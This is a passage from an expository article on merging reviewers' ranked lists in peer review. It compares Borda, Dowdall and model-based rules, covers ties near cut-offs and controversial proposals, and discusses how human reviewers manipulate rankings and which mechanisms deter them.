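Agreement between halves is weaker evidence than closeness to a known true order, because both halves can share the same error. In the simulated rounds, though, the rules with the highest agreement between halves also produced the orders closest to the true one.

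Borda did far worse in a simulation in Zhang and Chen's *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (2025). Raters ranked three to five items each, and in about four lists out of five, all the items came from the same half of the true order. Borda got 32% to 37% of pairs wrong, against 1% to 20% for the Plackett–Luce method. Zhang and Chen's own method, which like Kemeny's rule looks for the order that agrees with the most comparisons, got at most 9% wrong. More data would not have helped Borda, since there were already 10,000 raters when there were 100 items.

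Zhang and Chen explain that Borda scores in this design mainly reflect how an item does against its local competition. An item at the top of the weaker half wins most of its comparisons, and one at the bottom of the stronger half loses most of them, so the weaker item finishes ahead. The draw also made some items up to three times as likely to appear as others, which distorts raw totals and probably accounts for part of the error. When the lists follow Plackett–Luce, a rough calculation suggests that dividing each item's points by its number of appearances would cut Borda's error from about 36% to about 20%. Dividing can't remove the remaining 20%, which comes from the separate halves.

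A random regular assignment avoids both problems, whereas matching proposals to reviewers by topic can bring back the uneven competition.

Borda can be less accurate than a fitted model even when items are drawn almost equally often. Zhang and Chen also simulated 10,000 pairwise comparisons among 100 items, about as many as 100 raters would supply by ranking fifteen items each. When the results followed the Bradley–Terry model, which is Plackett–Luce for pairs, Borda misordered 7.1% of pairs and the fitted model 3.8%. Some of this gap again comes from some items appearing more often than others.

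By contrast, *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) found almost no difference in accuracy between Borda, Bradley–Terry and a random-walk method called Rank Centrality in tests with 50 items. Accuracy depended mainly on the quality of the comparisons. This is expected if every pair of items is compared once, because all items then face the same opposition. A model so has no differences in opposition to correct for, and the Bradley–Terry order always matches the order of the win totals.

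These results show that how items are assigned to raters matters more than the scoring rule. If the organiser assigns items at random and gives each the same number of reviews, a model-based method can correct only for chance differences between opponents, and with human raters that correction helps little. The choice among rules that use only an item's own ranks also matters little, and Caragiannis and colleagues found Borda close to the best of these. If the assignment tends to put items of similar strength in the same list, a method that adjusts for opponents is worth the extra effort.

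### Shared errors and disagreement about merit

In all the simulations with noisy raters, the raters err independently, which is why adding more lists brings the merged order closer to the truth. Real reviewers in the same field have read the same papers and may share biases. Suppose that every reviewer in a group of 100 places a certain proposal ten places too low, perhaps because its method is out of fashion. Its expected normalised score falls by about 0.1 whatever the list length. With lists of three, chance errors would hide a bias of that size. Lists of twenty would make the score much more precise without reducing the bias.

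A simulation also needs one order to count as correct. If half the reviewers value bold projects and the other half value safe ones, their lists may differ greatly even if they all judge carefully. Scoring those lists against a single true order treats half of the judgements as mistakes, and the merged order may lie between the two views and match neither.

Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, analysed more than 160,000 reviews of telescope proposals and found that individual reviewers' ranks for the same proposal varied widely, both when applicants reviewed one another and when expert panels scored proposals before meeting. The panels' discussions removed only part of the variation. Carpenter and Corvillón conclude that the spread comes from differences in reviewers' judgement and not from the use of applicants as reviewers. The ranks alone can't show how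 much of the spread is error and how much is a real difference of opinion about good science, because both would scatter the ranks in the same way.

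## Which items reach the top and which are displaced

Ties, weak opponents and divided opinion can all change which items end up at the top of the merged order.

### Ties at the maximum score

An item scores the maximum of 1 if it comes first in all m of its lists. Suppose raters are accurate and N is much larger than m. An item at percentile q is compared with m(m−1) others, each worse with probability q, so it ranks above them all with probability about q^(m(m−1)).

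Adding up this probability over all N items gives the expected number of perfect scores. The percentiles run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/(N−1), so the sum is close to N−1 times the area under the curve q^(m(m−1)), plus half the sum of the curve's heights at its two ends. The area is 1/(m(m−1)+1) and the heights are 0 and 1, so

expected number of items scoring 1 ≈ (N−1)/(m(m−1)+1) + 1/2.

This is about 33 of 100 items for lists of two, and 18 of 1,000 for lists of eight.

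A shorter argument gives nearly the same answer. If an item never meets the same opponent twice, it and its opponents form a random group of m(m−1)+1 items. Each member of the group is equally likely to be the best, so N/(m(m−1)+1) items should win every comparison. The first formula gives a slightly higher number because it allows for repeated opponents, which make a perfect score more likely.

No choice of points can break these ties, because all the tied items have the same ranks. Caragiannis and colleagues imagine a certificate that places a student in the top 10% of a class of 33,000. With lists of six, about 1,065 papers in that class, including the best one, would tie for first place, and nobody could tell from the ranks which was best.

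Careless raters reduce the number of ties without making the top of the merged order more reliable. If each rater has a 10% chance of returning a random order, the number of perfect scores among 1,000 items falls from 18 to about nine, and the best item has a 48% chance of being among them.

### A fixed share or a fixed number

The table shows what share of the selected items belong in the selection when accurate raters rank lists of eight. It compares an organiser who selects the top tenth of the items with one who always selects ten.

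| Items N | Accuracy when selecting the top 10% | Accuracy when selecting the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 84% | 6% |

Items near the top-ten cut-off lose fewer comparisons in larger groups. With lists of eight, an item with a tenth of the group above it loses five or six of its 56 comparisons, whatever the size of the group. The tenth-best item of 100 loses about five. But the tenth-best of 1,000 loses only one comparison in every two rounds of 56, and the tenth-best of 10,000 loses one in every twenty rounds. In the group of 10,000, about 176 items have perfect scores, so the organiser has to draw lots among them for the ten places.

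Lists must grow roughly with the square root of N to stay as accurate for a fixed number of places. Matching the 85% in the first row would take lists of about 24 entries for 1,000 items and 75 for 10,000. This matters when allocating telescope time, because the available hours stay much the same when applications rise.

For a fixed share, longer lists help most at the start:

| List length m | Perfect scores among 1,000 items | Accuracy when selecting the top 10% |
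|---|---|---|
| 2 | 333 | 27% |
| 3 | 143 | 52% |
| 4 | 77 | 66% |
| 6 | 33 | 79% |
| 8 | 18 | 84% |
| 12 | 8 | 90% |

Even with accurate graders, about a fifth of the papers selected as the top tenth don't belong there. Pair recovery, the share of pairs ordered correctly, makes the selection look more accurate because most papers paired with a top paper are far below it and easy to tell apart from it. For lists of six and accurate graders, Caragiannis and colleagues report that Borda correctly orders 96.9% of the pairs that include a paper from the true top 10%, against 92.0% of all pairs. With graders who err as often as the students in their 2015 experiment, the figures are 87.2% and 79.6%.

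### Strong and weak lists

A rater has to give full points to the best item in a weak list and none to the worst item in a strong one. In a group of 25 with lists of seven, item 15 gets 6 points from a list with the weaker items 3, 5, 8, 9, 11 and 12, and 0 from a list with the stronger items 18 to 23. Several lists like the first could move item 15 to the top, as in the example by Naghizadeh and Liu, but that is very unlikely.

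The items that benefit in practice come from just below the cut-off. If the funder can support four of the 25 proposals and raters are accurate, a normal approximation gives these chances of winning a place:

- Item 23: about 96%
- Item 22, the last that deserves a place: about 70%
- Item 21: about 27%
- Item 20: about 9%
- Item 18: less than 1%

On average, more than nine places in ten go to the right proposals. A swap between items 21 and 22 matters more the further apart they are in quality, but ranks don't record that distance. Merrifield and Saari weren't troubled by small shifts near the cut-off, because they thought choices among middling applications were fairly arbitrary under any system.

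### Proposals that divide reviewers

Disagreement among reviewers can displace stronger proposals than those an unlucky draw usually displaces. Naghizadeh and Liu simulated 25 proposals ranked in lists of seven, with funding for 15% of the proposals. They made one proposal controversial, so that each of its reviewers was equally likely to see it as five places better or five places worse than its true merit. All judgements also included a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2.5 places.

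Controversy lowered the chance of funding for a proposal of merit 23, which would normally succeed, and raised it for one of merit 17, which would normally fail. Naghizadeh and Liu concluded that, among equally controversial proposals, the process gives the weaker ones an unfair advantage.

The expected points per list, calculated from their assumptions, show where the two effects come from. The maximum is 6.

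| Merit | Not controversial | From a supporter | From a critic | Average if controversial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 5.38 | 5.90 | 4.35 | 5.12 |
| 17 | 4.00 | 5.07 | 2.86 | 3.96 |

The proposal of merit 23 already has nearly the maximum score, so a supporter can raise it by only half a point, while a critic lowers it by a full point. Its average falls just below that of the uncontroversial proposal of merit 22, so it drops from third place to fourth, at the cut-off. By a rough calculation, its chance of funding falls from about 85% to about 60%.

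The ceiling hardly affects the proposal of merit 17. Supporters add about as much to its score as critics remove, so its average barely changes. But its score now varies more, which raises its chance of reaching the top four from less than 1% to 2% or 3%. It can get there if most of its seven reviewers happen to be supporters. The strong proposal is therefore harmed much more than the weak one is helped, and Naghizadeh and Liu's phrase "favouring mediocrity" overstates the help to the weak one.

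The simulation also defines a controversial proposal's merit as the midpoint between the two opinions. If the supporters are right, the proposal is the best in the group and losing it is a worse mistake than the midpoint implies, but if the critics are right, it should not receive funding at all.

Strong disagreement is common in real reviews. Carpenter and Corvillón found that about 26% of the proposals that ALMA's applicants reviewed in lists of ten received both a first and a last place. Random ranking would have produced 41%. Reviewers disagreed less about the highest-ranked proposals, whose ranks had a typical spread of 2.1 places, compared with 2.8 for those in the middle. Some of this difference is inevitable, because a proposal with several bad ranks can't have an average good enough for the top.

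The best rule for error-prone graders, described in the section on theorems, gives less weight to a single bad rank than Borda does. For graders who follow the Mallows variant used by Caragiannis and colleagues, it ranks a paper with six first places highest, followed by one with five firsts and a last, then one with five firsts and a second. A second place often means that a competent grader saw a better paper, while a last place after five firsts probably comes from a poor grader. Borda gives the paper with the last place 25 points out of 30 and the paper with the second place 29. No other scale of points could reverse that order, because last place never earns more than second.

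This reasoning holds only if dissenting rankings are random error. A grant reviewer who ranks everyone else's favourite last may be the only one who noticed that the experiment can't work.

### Majority favourites and consensus choices

When people disagree because they want different things, there may be no mistake to correct. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

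| Option | First places | Borda points (2, 1, 0) | Dowdall points (1, 1/2, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 3.67 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 3.50 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2.00 |

Borda elects B, although most voters put A first. It therefore fails what *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) calls the majority criterion, which requires a majority's first choice to win.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) describes the Borda winner as the option that needs the fewest swaps with neighbouring options to come first on every ballot, which makes it the closest to being everyone's first choice. B wins because it needs only three swaps, one on each of the first three ballots. A needs four, because two voters put it last, and C needs eight.

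The majority that Borda can overrule grows with the number of options. In the worst case for option A, all its supporters rank the same rival second, and everyone else ranks that rival first and A last. With N options, A then loses unless its share of first places is at least (N−1)/N, which is two-thirds for three options and six-sevenths for seven.

The Dowdall rule gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Desmond Dowdall devised it in 1971 as Nauru's secretary for justice, and Nauru still uses it to elect its parliament. In the example above, it elects A. An option that two-thirds of the voters put first always wins, however many options there are.

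Recounting Nauru's October 2025 election with Borda points gives three of the 19 seats to different candidates. In one district with two seats and five candidates, Bingham Agir won the second seat with 112 first places and 228 last places on 488 ballots. Borda points put Bingham Agir fifth and give the seat to Jansen Palik Agir, who had 44 first places but only 48 last places. The recount assumes that people would have voted the same way under Borda's rule, though they might not have.

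Steeper points have a cost of their own, because they can elect an option that would lose a head-to-head vote against every other option. Such an option is called a Condorcet loser. Suppose 11 voters submit these rankings:

- Three rank A, B, C.
- Two rank A, C, B.
- Three rank B, C, A.
- Three rank C, B, A.

A wins under Dowdall scoring, with 7 points to 6.67 for B and 6.5 for C, even though six of the 11 voters rank A below both B and C. Under Borda scoring, B wins with 12 points, followed by C with 11 and A with 10.

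Borda is the only points rule that never elects a Condorcet loser, a result that *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) credits to Fishburn and Gehrlein in 1976. According to the paper, even a scale close to Borda's, with points of 1, 0.499 and 0, elects a Condorcet loser on some sets of ballots where a simple count of first places does not.

In peer review, a steeper points scale would help a proposal with a few strong supporters. Suppose one proposal's ranks in lists of seven are 1, 1, 1, 1, 6, 7 and 7, and another comes second in all seven of its lists. The second proposal wins by 35 points to 25 under Borda scoring, but the first wins by 4.45 to 3.50 under Dowdall scoring.

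An item may rank first in a short list only because the other items were weak, and a steeper points scale gives that luck more weight. Equal steps between places are the best choice when raters are accurate (see the section on theorems), and they did better than Dowdall's scale in the simulation by Chen and colleagues.

### Broad support or a penalty on bold work

Merrifield and Saari saw Borda's reflection of broad consensus, instead of a simple majority, as a great benefit. If a telescope belongs to the whole community, there is a good case for choosing projects that nearly everyone rates highly over projects that some people love and others think worthless. Averaging also keeps one reviewer's enthusiasm or hostility from deciding the outcome.

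The opposite view is that research advances through rare successes, so a project that four of seven reviewers rank first may be a better choice than one that all seven rank second. Merrifield and Saari themselves feared "conservative mediocrity", though mainly because reviewers who can earn a bonus for agreeing with the others may avoid supporting a risky project.

Since 2017, the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has let each reviewer in one of its programmes guarantee funding for one proposal, whatever its average score. The NSF has proposed trials of such votes, which are often called golden tickets. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) tested the idea behind them on 10,625 papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024.

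Wang ranked each year's rejected papers by several rules, selected the top papers under each rule, equal in number to 10% of that year's accepted papers, and compared how often other researchers cited them over the next two years. Papers with the highest mean scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). Selecting papers because one reviewer was unusually enthusiastic did about as well as a lottery.

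Ranking by the single highest score beat a lottery by 5.6 points, nearly as much as ranking by the mean, which beat it by 6.6. But papers with one very high score also tend to have high means, and the advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the mean. Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers with the same mean score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it above the estimated acceptance threshold. The two groups were cited almost equally.

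This is evidence against the idea that averaging discards a valuable signal, at least for typical papers. The evidence is weaker for exceptional papers, because the argument for bold work depends on a few very large successes and Wang measured average citations. The papers were also finished work, not proposals, and about 30% of them had no citation record that Wang could find. Wang also did not observe reviewers using real golden tickets, which they might save for cases where they know something their scores don't show.

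At ALMA, Carpenter and Corvillón checked whether review by applicants narrowed the range of topics at the top. On average, the top 15% of proposals covered 87% of the subject keywords found among all submissions, the same as under expert panels. Consensus scoring therefore doesn't seem to have pushed out whole topics. But Carpenter and Corvillón point out that these measures can't be used to tell whether it disadvantages novel or high-risk projects within a topic. The panels also averaged their members' scores, so a bias from averaging could affect both systems equally.

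### Remedies and their costs

Longer lists are the simplest remedy. Going from lists of eight to lists of twelve raises top-10% accuracy by six percentage points, but every rater has to read 50% more. Longer lists also make a controversial proposal's score more precise, but they don't remove the effect of the ceiling. In Naghizadeh and Liu's example, the proposal of merit 23 would settle in fourth place, so it would keep its funding if there were money for four proposals but lose it if there were money for three.

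Naghizadeh and Liu also suggest giving every reviewer a similar mix of strong and weak proposals, for example by sorting the proposals in a preliminary round. This prevents unusually weak lists, but too much balancing makes the best proposals harder to tell apart. Suppose the preliminary round sorts 100 proposals into seven bands, and every list contains one proposal from each. If the bands are correct, accurate raters always put the top-band proposal first. All 14 or so proposals in that band then score 1, compared with about three perfect scores under random lists of seven. The lists reproduce the bands but can't show which proposals in the top band are better.

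Putting every pair of proposals together on at least one list avoids this problem without a preliminary round, but it works only for small groups (see the section on theorems).

A second round for the leading proposals raises accuracy much more per review than longer lists do. With 1,000 proposals and money for ten, one round with lists of eight takes 8,000 reviews and has a top-10 accuracy of 44%. If accurate reviewers then rank the leading 100 proposals again in new lists of eight, the 800 extra reviews raise the accuracy to about 85%. Giving everyone lists of nine in a single round would take 1,000 extra reviews and raise it only to a little over 50%.

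The second round takes extra time, and it works this well only if reviewers can tell the leaders apart. Merrifield and Saari's simulated referees, with their ten-place uncertainty, can't order 19% of all pairs among 100 applications, and this rises to 76% among the best 20. In a second round for those 20, they would mostly be guessing. The organiser also has to find reviewers. The leading applicants have the most to gain from ranking their rivals low, and outside experts add to the cost.

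Merrifield and Saari propose a final step in which experts check only the approved applications for fatal problems, such as proposing a study that someone has already done. This takes less work than checking every application, because the workload depends on the number of approvals. The check can remove an application that should not have reached the top, but it can't restore one that the ranking displaced.

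Naghizadeh and Liu suggest using the spread of the ranks to identify controversial proposals, then sending these to their reviewers or a panel for discussion. They expect few such cases, but at ALMA, discussing every proposal that received both a first and a last place would mean more than 400 discussions a year. Letting reviewers read one another's comments takes less work but changes little. When ALMA's reviewers could see the other reviews of the proposals they had ranked and revise their own lists, they changed only 6.5% of the ranks. An organiser could instead reserve discussion for controversial proposals close to the cut-off, where a few points can change the decision.

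## Game theory: dishonest rankings and the rules meant to deter them

So far we have assumed that raters rank honestly, even if they rank badly. In peer review, however, raters compete with the people whose work they rank. They don't rank their own proposals, but they can improve their chances by ranking strong rivals low. Olckers and Walsh (2022), in *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, survey contests of this kind and report that people do manipulate them, for example by marking down colleagues who want the same promotion. An organiser can reward honest lists, look for dishonest ones, or choose a rule under which a rater's list doesn't affect the result for their own proposal.

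### Reversed lists

The crudest dishonest list is the honest one turned upside down. An item at percentile q expects a share q of the available points from an accurate rater, and 1−q from one who reverses. Naghizadeh and Liu show that if e of item i's m raters reverse their lists and the others rank accurately,

expected normalised score = (1 − e/m) × (i−1)/(N−1) + (e/m) × (N−i)/(N−1).

With N = 25 and m = 7, item 23 has an expected score of 0.917 if everyone ranks accurately. One reversed ranking lowers this to (6/7) × 0.917 + (1/7) × 0.083 = 0.798, a loss of 5 of the item's 42 possible points. Neighbouring items' expected scores are 0.042 apart, so the item drops nearly three places.

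Reversing a list lowers items above the middle of the order and raises those below it. This helps a strong applicant, whose closest rivals are also strong, but a weak applicant who does it only gives points to rivals of similar merit. In Naghizadeh and Liu's simulation, with funding for 15% of the 25 proposals, the applicant who submitted item 21 was just below the cut-off, and reversing raised their chance of funding by about 30 percentage points. Nearly four in five of the lists this applicant could receive contain at least one of the four better proposals, so there is usually a stronger rival to rank lower.

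Applicants rarely know where their own proposal stands, but this uncertainty does little to deter dishonest ranking. Naghizadeh and Liu point out that reversing the ranking helps an applicant whose proposal turns out to be strong, and that a weak proposal had little chance anyway.

### Ranking the closest rivals last

A dishonest rater can do better than reversing an honest ranking. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) reports a game in which 20 players each had a value from 1 to 20 and ranked four of the others, and Borda points decided the final order. When everyone else was honest, reversing gained a player nothing on average over the 20 positions. Ranking the others by how far their values were from the player's own, most distant first, helped the player at every position. For example, a player with value 10 who was shown players with values 16, 12, 7 and 2 would submit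 the order 2, 16, 7, 12.

The players were 55 students on a graduate AI course who were told to manipulate. In the first round, half of those whose strategy was clear reversed their lists and 37% ranked by distance. By the fourth round, 96% ranked by distance. In the fifth round, the students played against one another instead of against honest bots, and 16% switched to a strategy designed to beat opponents who rank by distance.

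The students knew the exact value of every player they ranked and had no reason to feel guilty, so we can't infer from the game how many reviewers would cheat. But the game does show that people who want to cheat soon find an effective way.

### Rewarding agreement with the merged order

Merrifield and Saari knew that Borda's rule could not prevent tactical voting. They cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that any voting rule with more than two possible winners either leaves the decision to one voter or sometimes rewards a dishonest vote. But an observatory has an advantage over the organiser of an ordinary election, because it can reward good refereeing with telescope time, which all its voters want.

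They measure a rater's quality by comparing the rater's list with the merged order. For each item in the list, take the difference between its place there and its place among the same m items in the merged order. Add up these differences to get a distance D. The largest possible distance is m²/2, rounded down, which is 24 for lists of seven. The quality is then

Q = 1 − D / (largest possible distance),

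so a rater who agrees perfectly scores 1 and one who reverses the order scores 0. Merrifield and Saari also suggest leaving the rater's own list out of the merged order for this comparison, since otherwise raters would get some credit for agreeing with themselves.

The organiser then moves the rater's own application. For example, Merrifield and Saari suggest moving it up if Q is above 0.6 and down if Q is below 0.3. In a field of 100, they consider moves of up to ten places acceptable, since these are within their simulated referees' margin of error. If nearly all raters do a good job, their applications move up together and the order hardly changes.

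To test the measure, Q, Merrifield and Saari simulated 100 applicants, of whom 85% ranked competently, 10% ranked at random and 5% reversed their lists. If we ignore the competent raters' small errors, an item at percentile q has an expected score of 0.10 + 0.80q. The best application's expected score is therefore only 0.90, and the gaps between neighbouring items' expected scores shrink by a fifth. Merrifield and Saari found it fairly easy to tell the three kinds of rater apart by their Q values. Dropping the raters with very low values and merging the remaining lists brought the scores closer to the true order.

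Good and bad raters would be harder to tell apart in practice. A random order has an average Q of about 1/3, just above the suggested penalty line. Of the 5,040 possible orders of seven items, 43% score below 0.3 and would be penalised, while 6% score above 0.6 and would earn a reward. More than half of the raters who rank at random would therefore escape the penalty. The simulated cheats were also unusually easy to catch, because they reversed everything whether or not it helped them. A rater who only moves the best of seven items to the bottom has a distance of 12, which gives a Q of 0.5 and no penalty.

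### The bonus in the NSF trial

NSF used the same distance but made the reward continuous. It added to each proposal's score

bonus = 2a × Q,

where a is the difference between the highest and lowest scores divided by N, roughly the average gap between neighbours. Perfect agreement was therefore worth about two places. NSF imposed no penalties other than a smaller bonus, and it did not drop any raters.

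In NSF's example, the merged order of seven proposals is A, B, C, D, E, F, G, and a reviewer submits D, A, E, G, F, B, C. The differences in position for A to G are 1, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 3, which add up to 18 out of a possible 24. Q is therefore 1 − 18/24 = 0.25, and the reviewer's own proposal gains half a place.

A reviewer who ranks at random has an average distance of 16, so this reviewer did worse than chance and still earned something. Random rankers earn two-thirds of a place on average. Reviewers who read all seven proposals carefully therefore gain at most about one and a third places over those who don't read them, which may not matter to an applicant far from the cut-off.

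The bonus deters reversal near the cut-off. In Naghizadeh and Liu's simulation, item 21's author gained by reversing when there was no bonus, but with the bonus, reversing lowered the author's chance of funding by about 8 percentage points. The bonus also slightly reduced accuracy. Even when every rater was honest, it changed proposals' chances of funding by up to about 4 points, with the losses falling mostly on those just above the cut-off.

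Naghizadeh and Liu tested only full reversal, and they acknowledge that other dishonest lists might lower rivals while still earning some bonus. Demoting a single rival does both. Suppose item 22 is the best in the list given to the author of item 21, who moves it from first to last and leaves the other six in order. Item 22 loses 6 points, or about 3.4 places. The author's distance is 12, so item 21 loses half the bonus, which is one place. Item 21 started one place behind item 22 and now leads it by about 1.4 places. On average, it is now level with item 20 in the contest for fourth place, whereas honest ranking would have left it fifth. A full reversal would drop item 21 a second place and put it behind item 20, which is why reversing doesn't help the author.

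### Collusion

The bonus does even less to deter two applicants from helping each other. Naghizadeh and Liu simulated a one-sided favour, in which one applicant puts an ally's proposal first and reverses the rest of the list. When the applicant who submitted item 18 did this for item 20, item 20's chance of funding rose by close to 30 percentage points, while item 18's chance fell by about 0.3 percentage points.

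Most of this gain comes from pushing rivals down. An accurate rater would already give item 20 an average of 4.75 points out of 6, so ranking it first adds only 1.25 points, or 0.7 of a place. But each strong rival in the reversed part of the list drops by about three places.

The helper loses very little because item 18 already had less than a 1% chance of funding. A bonus that raises or lowers an item by two places can't deter someone who is four or more places below the funding cutoff. Naghizadeh and Liu warn that an applicant could arrange for a weak proposal to enter the round to gain a friendly reviewer. The applicants with items 22 and 23, who were both likely to be funded, gained only about 1 and 0.5 points when they agreed to put each other first and rank everything else honestly.

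The gain of 30 points also depends on the ally being assigned the right proposal. With 25 proposals and lists of seven, this happens 29% of the time, so the expected gain is about 9 points. More allies would raise the odds.

Such deals are in some ways easier when applicants review each other than when a panel reviews them. NSF sent everyone the full list of applicants so that they could declare conflicts of interest, but the list also showed them whom to approach. Two applicants who review each other can return a favour in the same round, whereas a panel member may have to wait years. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest collecting the names of people with conflicts before revealing the list, and never letting two applicants review each other, which blocks immediate exchanges but not one-sided favours. They also suggest that a panel look at the leading proposals, since it might catch one that a friend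 had promoted unfairly.

### Guessing the consensus

The bonus rewards agreement with other raters rather than accuracy, so an honest and accurate rater can lose it through an uneven draw. When weak lists lift item 15 too high, as in the earlier example, the rater who submitted item 22 may correctly place item 15 below better proposals and so disagree with the merged order. Item 22 then loses part of its bonus and may fall behind item 21, whose submitter had an easier list. Naghizadeh and Liu point out that this contradicts NSF's assurance that all reviewers' proposals move up equally if they all do an excellent job. Raters also lose some of the bonus if they receive a proposal that divides opinion.

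The bonus also puts weaker reviewers at a disadvantage. In another of their simulations, the reviewer who submitted item 23 made random errors while everyone else ranked perfectly, and the item's chance of funding fell as the errors grew. This is partly intended, because NSF wanted careful reviewing. But the funder is paying for the proposal, and someone can write an excellent one while being a poor judge of other people's.

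Critics also raise a more basic objection, comparing the scheme to a "Keynesian beauty contest". The name comes from a newspaper competition that John Maynard Keynes used in 1936 to explain the stock market. Readers picked the prettiest faces from a set of photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose picks came closest to the average. A sensible reader therefore chose the faces that other readers would choose, and the others were reasoning the same way. In the NSF trial, as in Merrifield and Saari's scheme, reviewers were explicitly told to predict the group's ranking.

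Suppose a reviewer thinks that an unusual proposal is the best of seven but expects the group to place it fifth. If the reviewer is right about the group and agrees with it on the order of the other six, putting the proposal first adds 8 to the distance and loses the reviewer two-thirds of a place. Putting it fifth carries no penalty. Reviewers whose own opinion is their best guess at everyone else's do best by ranking honestly, so the penalty falls on those who know or believe something that their colleagues don't, and whose dissent would often be the most useful information in the round.

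If reviewers expect one another to favour famous laboratories, ranking by fame also earns the bonus, and the distance measure cannot distinguish that agreement from agreement about merit. Merrifield and Saari hoped to make good use of such expectations by telling all applicants to support exciting speculative work, because each would then expect the others to do so. That might work, but only if raters believe the others will follow the instruction.

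Some funders have treated consensus as a benefit. The announcement of a pilot at the US Department of Agriculture praised the method for encouraging reviews that "strive for consensus" (quoted in Steppi, Qu and colleagues, 2018, *Simulation Study on a New Peer Review Approach*).

Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2016), in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, share the objection but add that removing the bonus may be worse, since raters could then mark down their rivals without penalty. Naghizadeh and Liu propose rewarding good reviews in another way, such as with a lighter reviewing load in the next round. This would encourage effort and leave the current order unchanged. But it's hard to know how much a lighter load would matter to someone who could win a grant by cheating. And if the organiser still measures quality by agreement, raters gain by guessing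 the consensus.

### Dropping and detecting dishonest raters

Dropping the raters who disagree most, or giving their lists less weight, creates a new way to cheat. *Peer Selection with Noisy Assessments* (Lev, Mattei and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works. Suppose Ann ranks Ben's proposal low, and both also review a third proposal. Ben can rank the third proposal so that Ann looks out of line with the others. If the organiser then gives Ann's list less weight, Ben's score improves.

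Their solution is to split the raters into two halves and have each person review only proposals from the other half, so that nobody reviews the same item as their own reviewers. If Ann reviews Ben's proposal, they are in different halves and never review the same third proposal. Ben can still affect the weights of other raters, but none of those raters reviews his proposal. In their simulations, weighting raters this way made the selection more accurate. The weighting stops working if too few raters are accurate, because agreement with the majority is then no sign of quality.

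Stelmakh and colleagues devised a statistical test for manipulation in a whole round. For each rater, the test compares the final position of the rater's own item with its average position if the rater had submitted a random list, then adds up the differences over all raters. To judge the total, the organiser repeats the calculation many times with ownership of the items shuffled among the raters. If raters help their real items much more than randomly assigned ones, some of them are probably cheating.

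With the threshold set for false alarms in at most 5% of honest rounds, the organisers of the student game could detect the manipulation in 57% to 100% of trials against honest bots if they had impartial rankings for comparison, and in 1% to 17% if they did not. An observatory with impartial rankings of every proposal would have little need for peer review, but one without them could collect them for a sample of past rounds. The test also assumes that raters' honest opinions are unrelated to their own work. An astronomer who proposes bold projects and sincerely prefers them could violate that assumption without cheating.

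### Making a rater's list irrelevant to the rater's own item

A selection rule is strategyproof, or impartial, if no rater can affect their own item's chances of being selected. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out such rules, because the requirement is narrower than in an ordinary election. Raters may still influence which of the other items win.

The best-known method is partitioning. The organiser divides the applicants into groups, has each applicant review only proposals from other groups, and awards a fixed number of places within each group. An applicant's list then can't affect whether their own proposal wins a place.

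Funding a fixed number of proposals from each group works badly when the strong proposals are unevenly spread. Suppose an organiser splits 25 proposals at random into groups of 12 and 13 and funds two from each. The best four proposals split evenly between the groups only 41% of the time. In the other 59%, at least one of them goes unfunded, even if every ranking is perfect.

Exact Dollar Partition, the method proposed by Aziz and colleagues, lets the reviews decide how many places each group gets:

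1. Every rater reviews m items from other groups, and the organiser scales the rater's points so that they add up to 1. For Borda points in lists of seven, this means dividing by 21.
2. Each group's quota is T times the share of all the points that its items received.
3. If the quotas are not whole numbers, a lottery rounds each one up or down so that exactly T places are filled and each group gets its quota on average.
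4. Within each group, the items with the most points win its places.

In the paper's example, eight people in four groups of two compete for five places, and the groups' quotas are 1.22, 1.22, 1.02 and 1.55. Each group gets one place. The fifth place goes to the fourth group with probability 0.55 and to the third with probability 0.02.

Under this method, raters can't use their rankings to benefit themselves. Each rater gives exactly 1 point in total, all of it to other groups, so the rater's list doesn't affect their own group's points or quota. Only raters outside a group rank the items within it.

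The lottery is necessary. Without one, a group's number of places would have to depend only on its own quota, because otherwise its members could change that number by shifting points between the other groups. But if the rule also treated all groups alike, it would round two quotas of 1.5 in the same direction, giving the two groups a total of four places or two instead of three.

#### The price in wrong selections

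Aziz and colleagues simulated rounds similar to the NSF trial, with 130 proposals, 30 places and four groups. Exact Dollar Partition selected about one more proposal from outside the true top 30 on average than plain Borda scoring with honest raters, and two more in the worst case. Partitioning with fixed places selected roughly one more such proposal than Exact Dollar Partition.

That loss of accuracy is worth accepting only if manipulation would do more damage. By a rough calculation for lists of seven, plain Borda scoring selects about three wrong proposals out of 30 when raters are accurate, and one more if 5% of them reverse their lists. Exact Dollar Partition therefore prevents roughly as many errors as it causes if it stops six or seven people out of 130 from reversing their lists. It can't stop people who do so out of spite, because it removes only the motive of helping one's own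 item.

Equally spaced points limit how closely a group's quota can match its number of strong proposals. Replacing an average proposal in a group with one from the top 30 entitles that group to one more place, but raises its quota by only about 0.2. Aziz and colleagues give an example where the method selects exactly the right winners, but its raters divide their points among only a few favourites, which a Borda list doesn't allow.

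Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov (2020), in *PEERNOMINATION*, avoid separate contests by judging each item on its own. An item wins if at least half of its raters place it in the top T/N of their lists. With N = 130 proposals, T = 30 places and lists of seven, the top T/N is 1.62 items per list. First place counts as a nomination, second place counts as one with probability 0.62, and a proposal needs four nominations to win. The rule is strategyproof because your own list has no effect on the nominations your proposal receives.

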